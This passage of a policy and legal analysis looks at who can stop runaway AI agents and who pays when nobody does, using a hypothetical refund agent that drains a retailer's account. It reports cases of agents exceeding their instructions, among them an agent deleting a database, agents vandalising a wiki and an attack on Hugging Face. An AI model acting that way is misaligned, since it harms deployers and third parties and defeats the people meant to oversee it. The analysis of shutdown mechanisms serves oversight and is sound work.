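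Two models from rival companies judged the incidents, and the cases where they disagreed are doubtful enough to need another look. They agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of the incidents, and on whether a stop would have been feasible in 60%. Some of the agreement on the first question is easy to reach, because the right answer is usually "nothing". On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.46 on the first question and 0.32 on the second.

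Perez settled the disagreements personally or by applying rules written before that stage. Perez also rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models had agreed, and changed five. That sample was too small and selective to give an error rate, but it shows that both models can make the same mistake.

### Whether law or technology was missing

In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, Perez judges that somebody could have stopped the system but didn't. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but legal authority was missing in 506 and technology in 126. Perez concludes that for most harms the law is the weaker of the two.

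That conclusion depends heavily on one coding rule. Perez told the models to classify harm from AI-generated content on platforms, such as deepfakes, as a legal gap, because the main thing missing was a duty to remove it. Claude's explanations refer to this rule in 331 of the 506 cases. Without them, legal gaps still outnumber technical ones, but only by 175 to 126. Someone who thinks platforms can't reliably detect deepfakes could reasonably classify many of the 331 as technical.

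The pattern reverses for agents, meaning systems that acted over several steps with little supervision. Where a stop was missing, the gap was technical in 30 cases and legal in five. But 23 of those 30 systems were vehicles or robots and only six were software agents, so the incident record offers very little evidence about agents like the retailer's.

### A working stop at every site

Perez proposes requiring everyone who controls a place where an agent can be halted to maintain a working stop there and use it when ordered. The six places are the model, the agent's connections to its tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the chips and the power supply. Before launch, all of these parties would have to be bound by a plan for stopping the agent.

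The plan might be the most useful part, because the retailer, the payment company and the warehouse would know in advance whom to call, which work to cancel first and which token to keep until the cancellations had gone through. Negotiating it would take the retailer some effort, but much less than working it out during an emergency.

However, the six places do not include the tool host's own systems. Perez treats payments and messages that an agent has already sent as a blind spot, because no stop at the six places can undo them. The refunds in the payment company's queue fall into that blind spot, although the company could often still drop them. The duty should therefore extend to tool hosts, at least those whose tools move money, delete data or control equipment. It would make little sense to impose it on every small website an agent might visit, such as the German wiki that agents overran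 in May.

Another of Perez's proposals does apply to tool hosts. The law could require a delay between certain instructions and their irreversible effects, for example by holding a transfer before it settles or keeping deleted data recoverable. Such a rule would have let PocketOS quickly recover the database that an agent deleted. Perez would limit the delay to actions dangerous enough to justify it and make exceptions where waiting would do harm.

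### Emergency powers over infrastructure

Perez would also let a government agency order cloud companies, operators of the gateways that carry agents' requests, and model hosts to interrupt a particular activity if necessary to prevent serious and imminent harm.

Such a power might not have helped Hugging Face. Hugging Face would probably have shut the agents out before an official could receive its report, trace part of the attack to the cloud company Modal and order Modal to cut them off.

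The agents stayed on the German wiki for about four weeks, which would have left plenty of time for an order. But vandalised pages on a little-used wiki are not the serious harm that Perez has in mind.

The power seems most useful against an attack that lasts for days and crosses many companies, some of which refuse to help. The Conficker computer worm, which began spreading in 2008, was such an attack. Security firms, internet registries and service providers worked together to contain it, but one participant said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". An agency with Perez's power could have forced companies within its own country to act, but it would still have needed foreign governments to deal with the rest.

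### Access to evidence

An official who orders a stop needs evidence, and the AI's developer usually holds most of it. Perez proposes giving deployers access to the developer's test records for the system. Deployers would also report serious incidents to the authority and the provider at the same time, whereas article 26 of the AI Act requires them to inform the provider first. If a deployer supplied credible evidence of danger, the authority would have to evaluate the system and give a reasoned decision by a deadline.

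This would help a retailer that bought its instalment agent from a vendor. The retailer can see who is being refused credit, but it can't tell whether the vendor already knew about the problem. A deadline would also stop the authority from leaving the complaint unanswered for months. False or trivial complaints could overwhelm a small agency if it interpreted "credible" too loosely.

Perez would also give outside evaluators an enforceable right to inspect models and contest the developer's findings. Some developers have voluntarily promised access, but they could withdraw that promise if an evaluator found something embarrassing. Confidentiality rules would have to protect trade secrets and details that attackers could exploit.

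These rights mainly concern developers and deployers, but other companies may hold the evidence, as Modal did after the July break-in. The payment company's log would be just as important to the retailer. An evidence rule for agents should therefore let an authority tell any company involved to preserve its records, even one that has done nothing wrong.

### Wrongful stops and abuse by governments

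Each new way to stop agents adds a risk of stopping the wrong one. An official who mistook a rush of genuine refunds for a malfunction could leave thousands of customers waiting for their money. A mistaken stop at a hospital or water company could do much more harm. The U.S. House of Representatives bill would require the Secretary to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the shutdown rules. Perez would require hospitals, banks and utilities to keep a minimum service running without AI. That would make any stop less dangerous, whether correct or mistaken, but these organizations would have to pay for staff and equipment they might never need.

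Governments can also misuse the power deliberately. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to stop producing illegal content, and regulators can suspend a service that refuses to make corrections. Perez describes the rules as built for information control. A government that treats criticism as illegal content could use the same power to suspend an AI service for repeating it. Democratic governments can be secretive about how they use such power. The United States did not publish its June order to Anthropic or disclose a specific security finding, so outsiders could not judge whether the order was justified.

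Controls built into chips would concentrate this power further. Mark Nitzberg, who directs a research centre on AI at the University of California, Berkeley, suggested to Hall that data-centre chips could stop working unless they received a message from the authorities every minute. This would stop a runaway agent even if nobody knew where it was. But if the transmitter failed, or an official chose not to send the message, every lawful business that relied on those chips could be shut down.

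A central disagreement is how early an official may act. The House bill lets an official act only after an incident has occurred, which makes it harder for officials to invent a pretext but may be too late for the victims. Perez would allow an order when serious harm is imminent. That could prevent the harm, but officials would have to rely on predictions, some of which would be wrong.

Perez's safeguards make the earlier power easier to accept. Each order would have to specify the activity, give reasons, set conditions for restarting and expire after a short period unless the agency showed the order was still necessary. Affected companies could seek a prompt review. The House bill provides for review but sets no expiry date or conditions for restarting, so a company that lost its appeal could remain shut down indefinitely.

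Existing American safety laws offer two models. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, an inspector who finds an imminent danger can't close a plant, so the government has to ask a court to do it. Under the Clean Air Act, the Environmental Protection Agency can issue its own order for up to sixty days if going to court first is impracticable. Sixty days without a judge's approval seems too long for an AI service, since a business that depended on the service might not survive. A better rule might let an agency order a pause of a day or two on its own and require a court's approval for anything longer. The agency could then act before queued payments cleared, and a government that used the power to silence a critic would soon have to justify the order to a judge.

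## Who answers when nobody stops the agent in time

Suppose the refund agent pays out £40,000 for 1,000 kettles that nobody returned, and no company or official stops it. The retailer loses the money first, because the refunds come from its account. Whether it can recover any of it depends mainly on its contracts with the other companies. Those contracts typically give the companies broad rights to stop an agent but hardly any duty to do so.

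### Rights to stop and duties to stop

Anthropic may suspend a customer under its *Commercial Terms of Service* if it reasonably believes that the customer is breaking its rules, that its services are at risk, or that the law forbids it to continue. It must make reasonable efforts to give written notice, but it is not liable for losses that the suspension causes. The customer is responsible for all activity under its account and for deciding when a person should review the model's output.

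These terms don't require Anthropic to stop a faulty refund agent, so the retailer normally bears the loss if Anthropic leaves it running. The retailer also bears the loss if Anthropic suspends the agent by mistake.

Similarly, the May 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement with business customers lets OpenAI suspend access if the law requires it, if the customer breaks the agreement, or to prevent a "Security Emergency", which includes any use that creates a credible risk of harm. That would cover an agent attacking other companies, but whether it covers one that only loses its own deployer's money is less clear. OpenAI must try to keep an emergency suspension narrow and to warn the customer first. These duties affect how OpenAI stops an agent, but they don't require it to stop one. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, indicates that the January 2026 version keeps the main grounds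 for suspension.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make users of its agentic features responsible for the agents' actions, any payments, and "oversight appropriate to the task". OpenAI may review or remove the outside apps that ChatGPT connects to, but has no obligation to.

Tool hosts reserve similar rights. According to ConductAtlas, the terms for Segment, Twilio's customer data service, let Twilio suspend an account without notice if it reasonably believes the customer's use is harming Twilio or anyone else. ConductAtlas also records that Instacart, a grocery delivery company, warns people who connect an automated system that they do so at their own risk.

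| Service | What the company may do | What it must do | Usual limit on what it owes the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's commercial services | Suspend some or all access | Try to give notice, and to restore access once the cause is fixed | 12 months' fees |
| Anthropic's beta services | The same | The same | $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is lower |
| OpenAI's business services | Limit or suspend access | Try to warn first, keep an emergency suspension narrow and help restore access | 12 months' fees, with exceptions such as gross negligence |

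Providers are also mostly entitled, rather than obliged, to monitor agents. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* allow it to keep and review conversations with certain advanced models, but don't commit it to reading them in time to help the customer. Customers must promptly tell Anthropic or OpenAI if they discover that somebody has broken into their account. Neither company's main agreement requires it to tell a customer that the customer's agent is misbehaving. OpenAI does send some such alerts, but a retailer would struggle to claim compensation if one never came.

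### What the liability caps leave

If the retailer spent £500 a month on Anthropic's model, it could normally recover at most £6,000 from Anthropic, even if it proved that Anthropic had caused the whole £40,000 loss. The cap covers negligence and strict product liability as far as the law allows. The terms also exclude indirect losses, such as lost profits.

The limit is much lower if Anthropic hosts the agent, even though hosting lets Anthropic stop more of what the agent does. Anthropic's hosted agent service was still in beta in November 2026, so the retailer could recover at most $1,000, or roughly twenty of the wrongful refunds.

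OpenAI's cap has an exception for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. If OpenAI's staff had known the agent was draining the retailer's account and ignored it, the retailer could argue that the cap didn't apply.

The caps bind only the companies that agreed to them. If the agent wrongly charged a shopper's card, the shopper could still sue the model provider for the full loss. But OpenAI's standard agreement makes business customers cover, without a cap, third-party claims related to the applications they build, so the retailer might have to pay OpenAI's costs as well as its own. Anthropic's equivalent clause is narrower and mainly covers claims about the customer's inputs or prohibited uses.

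A powerful buyer can get better terms. In the version of its agreement that the US government approved in April 2026, OpenAI dropped the customer's duty to cover such claims and its own right to suspend a customer simply for breaking the agreement. A kettle retailer probably couldn't negotiate either change.

### One company knew and another could act

Suppose the warehouse company notices that kettles aren't arriving. It has no control over refunds, and the payment company, which could drop the refunds waiting in its queue, doesn't know anything is wrong.

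According to a California Legislature analysis, a claimant proves negligence in that state by showing that the defendant owed a duty of care, broke it and thereby caused the damage. Courts in many other places apply a similar test. The payment company probably wasn't careless at first, because a £40 refund for a kettle looks ordinary. Its defence would be weaker if the retailer normally made twenty refunds a day and the company's own fraud alert had flagged the jump to 1,000.

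The warehouse company couldn't have stopped the refunds, but it could have told someone. A business usually has no legal duty to protect another from financial loss unless it has taken on that responsibility. If the warehouse company's contract required it to report missing returns daily and it didn't, the retailer could claim for breach of contract.

Suppose the warehouse emails the payment company at noon, when 600 refunds have gone out and 400 are still in the queue. From then on, the payment company has the information and the ability to act. If it ignores the email and pays the rest, its inaction accounts for at most £16,000 of the loss. It could fairly reply that it shouldn't take orders about the retailer's account from another company, but it could have held the queue while it phoned the retailer.

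Even then, a negligence claim might fail, because courts in England and much of the United States restrict such claims when the loss is purely financial. The retailer would have a stronger claim under a contract that required the payment company to act on warnings. A court might also reduce the retailer's compensation because it hadn't compared the refunds with its own returns records.

### California's bar on blaming the AI

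Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* (2026), a company that deploys an agent can't escape liability by arguing that the agent autonomously caused the harm. The law, known as AB 316, passed in October 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI.

If a shopper sued over a wrongful charge, the retailer couldn't use that defence. It could still argue that it didn't cause the loss, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another company shared the blame. The prohibition, which the law firm Baker Botts calls "narrow but targeted", only removes a defence, so the shopper would still have to prove negligence or some other legal claim.

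The law may not apply to every company that could have stopped the agent. A payment company that only ran conventional software arguably didn't develop, modify or use the AI, so it could still blame the agent. However, a court might not accept this as an excuse for ignoring a specific warning.

The larger disputes will probably be over whether the harm was foreseeable. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that published accounts of agents exceeding their instructions have made this kind of harm foreseeable, even if nobody could predict a particular agent's next action. By that reasoning, a company that gives an agent power to delete data can't easily claim surprise when the agent deletes the wrong data, as happened at PocketOS. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy expects that jurors may treat unexpected behaviour as evidence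 of poor safeguards.

A company can take every reasonable precaution and still have an agent fail. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, therefore questions whether negligence is an adequate basis for these cases. Under negligence, the victim gets nothing if nobody was careless, however serious the harm. Strict liability makes a company pay without proof of carelessness.

### Product liability in the European Union

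The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies strict liability to software, including AI systems that people use over the internet. The claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after that date, so no court can have decided a case under it yet. If a country misses the deadline, victims there would mostly have to rely on the older law when suing a company, because a directive doesn't directly bind private parties.

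In the kettle case, the directive would cover neither the retailer's £40,000 loss nor a shopper's wrongful £40 charge, because only individuals can claim, and not for purely financial losses. PocketOS couldn't have claimed under it either, because the directive excludes data used for professional purposes.

It could apply if a photo-printing company's agent deleted customers' family photos. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, so customers could argue that an agent able to delete their photos should have had a working way to stop it. Blycha and colleagues point out that courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning after its release.

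The directive partly ties liability to continuing control. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it released the product. It loses that defence if the defect came from software, updates or connected services that it still controlled, or from its failure to provide a safety update. A company that hosts an agent and can change it every day would therefore find it harder to argue that its responsibility ended at launch. It also can't use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person under the directive.

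The directive also addresses cases where other companies hold the evidence. A court can order a defendant to disclose relevant records. If the defendant doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective, though the defendant can try to disprove this. If the provider had already erased a log, that might then matter less to the owner of the deleted photos.

### What courts have decided

Courts and tribunals have rejected attempts to shift blame onto AI, but mostly in cases about what the AI wrote. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In June 2026, a Munich court held Google liable for AI search summaries that falsely linked two publishers to scams. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) reports that Google argued users could check the sources themselves, but that the court treated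 the summaries as Google's own statements.

Two American rulings concern suppliers, but neither settled who should pay. In *Mobley v Workday* (2024), a federal court let a job applicant pursue a claim that a seller of AI screening software had acted as an agent of employers. In another case, a judge treated an AI system as a product at an early stage of the proceedings, according to the Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group that welcomed the ruling.

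A lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026 deals more directly with stopping an agent. The state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing powerful models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The allegations include the July attack on Hugging Face, so the case could show how courts treat a company that had both an early warning and the power to stop its agents. But the allegations are still unproven, and a state enforcing the law is in a different position from a business trying to recover its losses.

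Such cases matter more in the United States because the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules as a way to keep AI safe. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that experts doubt existing law covers rogue agents and that Congress is drafting bills.

### Blaming the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame for an automated system they barely controlled. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, but here a person absorbs the blame, which protects the system and its maker. A *liability sponge* is a person whose main function in practice is to absorb legal responsibility.

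In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone, but they also criticised Uber's safety practices. Prosecutors didn't charge Uber, while the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. The driver was partly to blame, but Uber had designed a job that relied on a person watching a mostly reliable machine for hours.

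The retailer's returns manager could be in a similar position. Suppose she has to approve 500 refunds a day, and one day she presses "cancel" but the tool keeps running, as happened in Khan's tests of agent frameworks. The record would show that she approved the refunds and had a stop button, but it might not show that she had only seconds to read each request or that the button didn't work.

The opposing view is that the deployer should bear the loss because it chose the agent, gave it access to the money, and profits from using it. In *AI and Liability* (Schneier 2026), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders start from the Munich ruling and argue that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. Someone harmed by the retailer's agent would then know whom to sue without having to work out which of six companies made the mistake.

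This argument supports holding the retailer responsible, but not its returns manager, who probably didn't choose the framework or set the number of approvals. Employers generally have to pay for harm that employees cause at work, but they can still discipline or dismiss the employee who pressed the button. A fair investigation would first check whether she had enough time, the right information and a working way to stop the agent.

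The argument is also weaker when the deployer couldn't have known what it was choosing. Some agents come with no documented way to stop them, and a buyer can't easily tell whether a documented stop works. It seems fairest for the retailer to compensate outsiders first and then recover money from any company that ignored a warning or supplied a stop that didn't work. The current caps often prevent the retailer from recovering that money.

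### Contracts that require a stop

The retailer could negotiate a duty to stop. For example, the payment company might promise to hold all queued refunds within ten minutes of a call from a named employee, and to cover any that go out after that deadline. If 50 refunds went out late, it would owe £2,000. It could also promise to call the retailer if anyone else gives it a credible warning.

A clause like this makes building a stop less risky for the payment company, because the company knows exactly when it has to use the stop and what a failure would cost. The clause should also protect the company from claims if it holds legitimate refunds at the retailer's request. Without that protection, staff might hesitate while money was leaving the account.

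Contracts do little for outsiders. OpenAI's agreement expressly gives third parties no rights, so a company attacked by an OpenAI customer's agent couldn't sue OpenAI for breaching it. Small deployers also have little power to change standard terms. Industry associations or regulators could help by publishing a standard clause for tools that move money or delete data.

### Insurance

Insurance could cover the retailer's £40,000 loss without a long argument about fault. An insurer could also charge less if the retailer limited the agent to twenty refunds an hour and tested its stop control every month. The discount would reward precautions before an accident, whereas a lawsuit comes afterwards.

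The payment company has a weaker incentive to build a stop. Its own insurer might reward it for building one. But once the retailer's insurer has paid the retailer, it could often take over the retailer's claims and sue the payment company for not using that stop. The two insurers would then argue about fault, a dispute the retailer had avoided.

Agents may also be hard to insure because a fault in one popular AI model could cause thousands of them to make the same mistake at once. Blycha and colleagues warn that imposing strict liability on deployers before they can manage and insure the risk could discourage them from using agents at all. They propose a register that ties each agent to a legally responsible person, which might help an insurer identify whose losses it was covering. They designed the system they recommend and have not yet tested it in practice.

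### Liability that follows the power to stop

A third approach would hold liable the company that could most easily have stopped the agent. This could help outsiders who have no contract, and it would give the payment company a reason to act on the noon email. But if a company is liable only because it has a way to stop the agent, it can avoid liability by not building one.

Internet law has already had this problem. In 1991 a New York court rejected a claim against the online service CompuServe over material it carried but hadn't reviewed. In 1995 another New York court treated its competitor Prodigy as the publisher of a user's post, partly because Prodigy screened what users wrote. Prodigy had tried harder than CompuServe to control harmful content and faced more liability as a result. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230, which protects services that remove material in good faith.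 It also protects many services that leave harmful material up, so it created little duty to act.

A rule for agents could avoid both problems by making liability depend on whether a company could reasonably have built a way to stop them, rather than whether it did. A payment company that could hold its queue at modest cost would then not escape liability by leaving out that control. A small website that could stop an agent only by closing to everyone wouldn't be liable for staying open. Courts might judge what was reasonable too harshly after an accident, so lawmakers would need to set minimum requirements for the most dangerous tools in advance.

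Perez argues that the rules should also assign responsibility for stops that fail, come too late or should never have happened. A tool host's duty could begin when it receives a specific warning, so it would not have to judge every refund itself. It would be liable for ignoring the warning but not for a short pause made in good faith. The deadline should run from when the warning arrives at a published address, because a company liable only for warnings its staff had read would have a reason not to read them.
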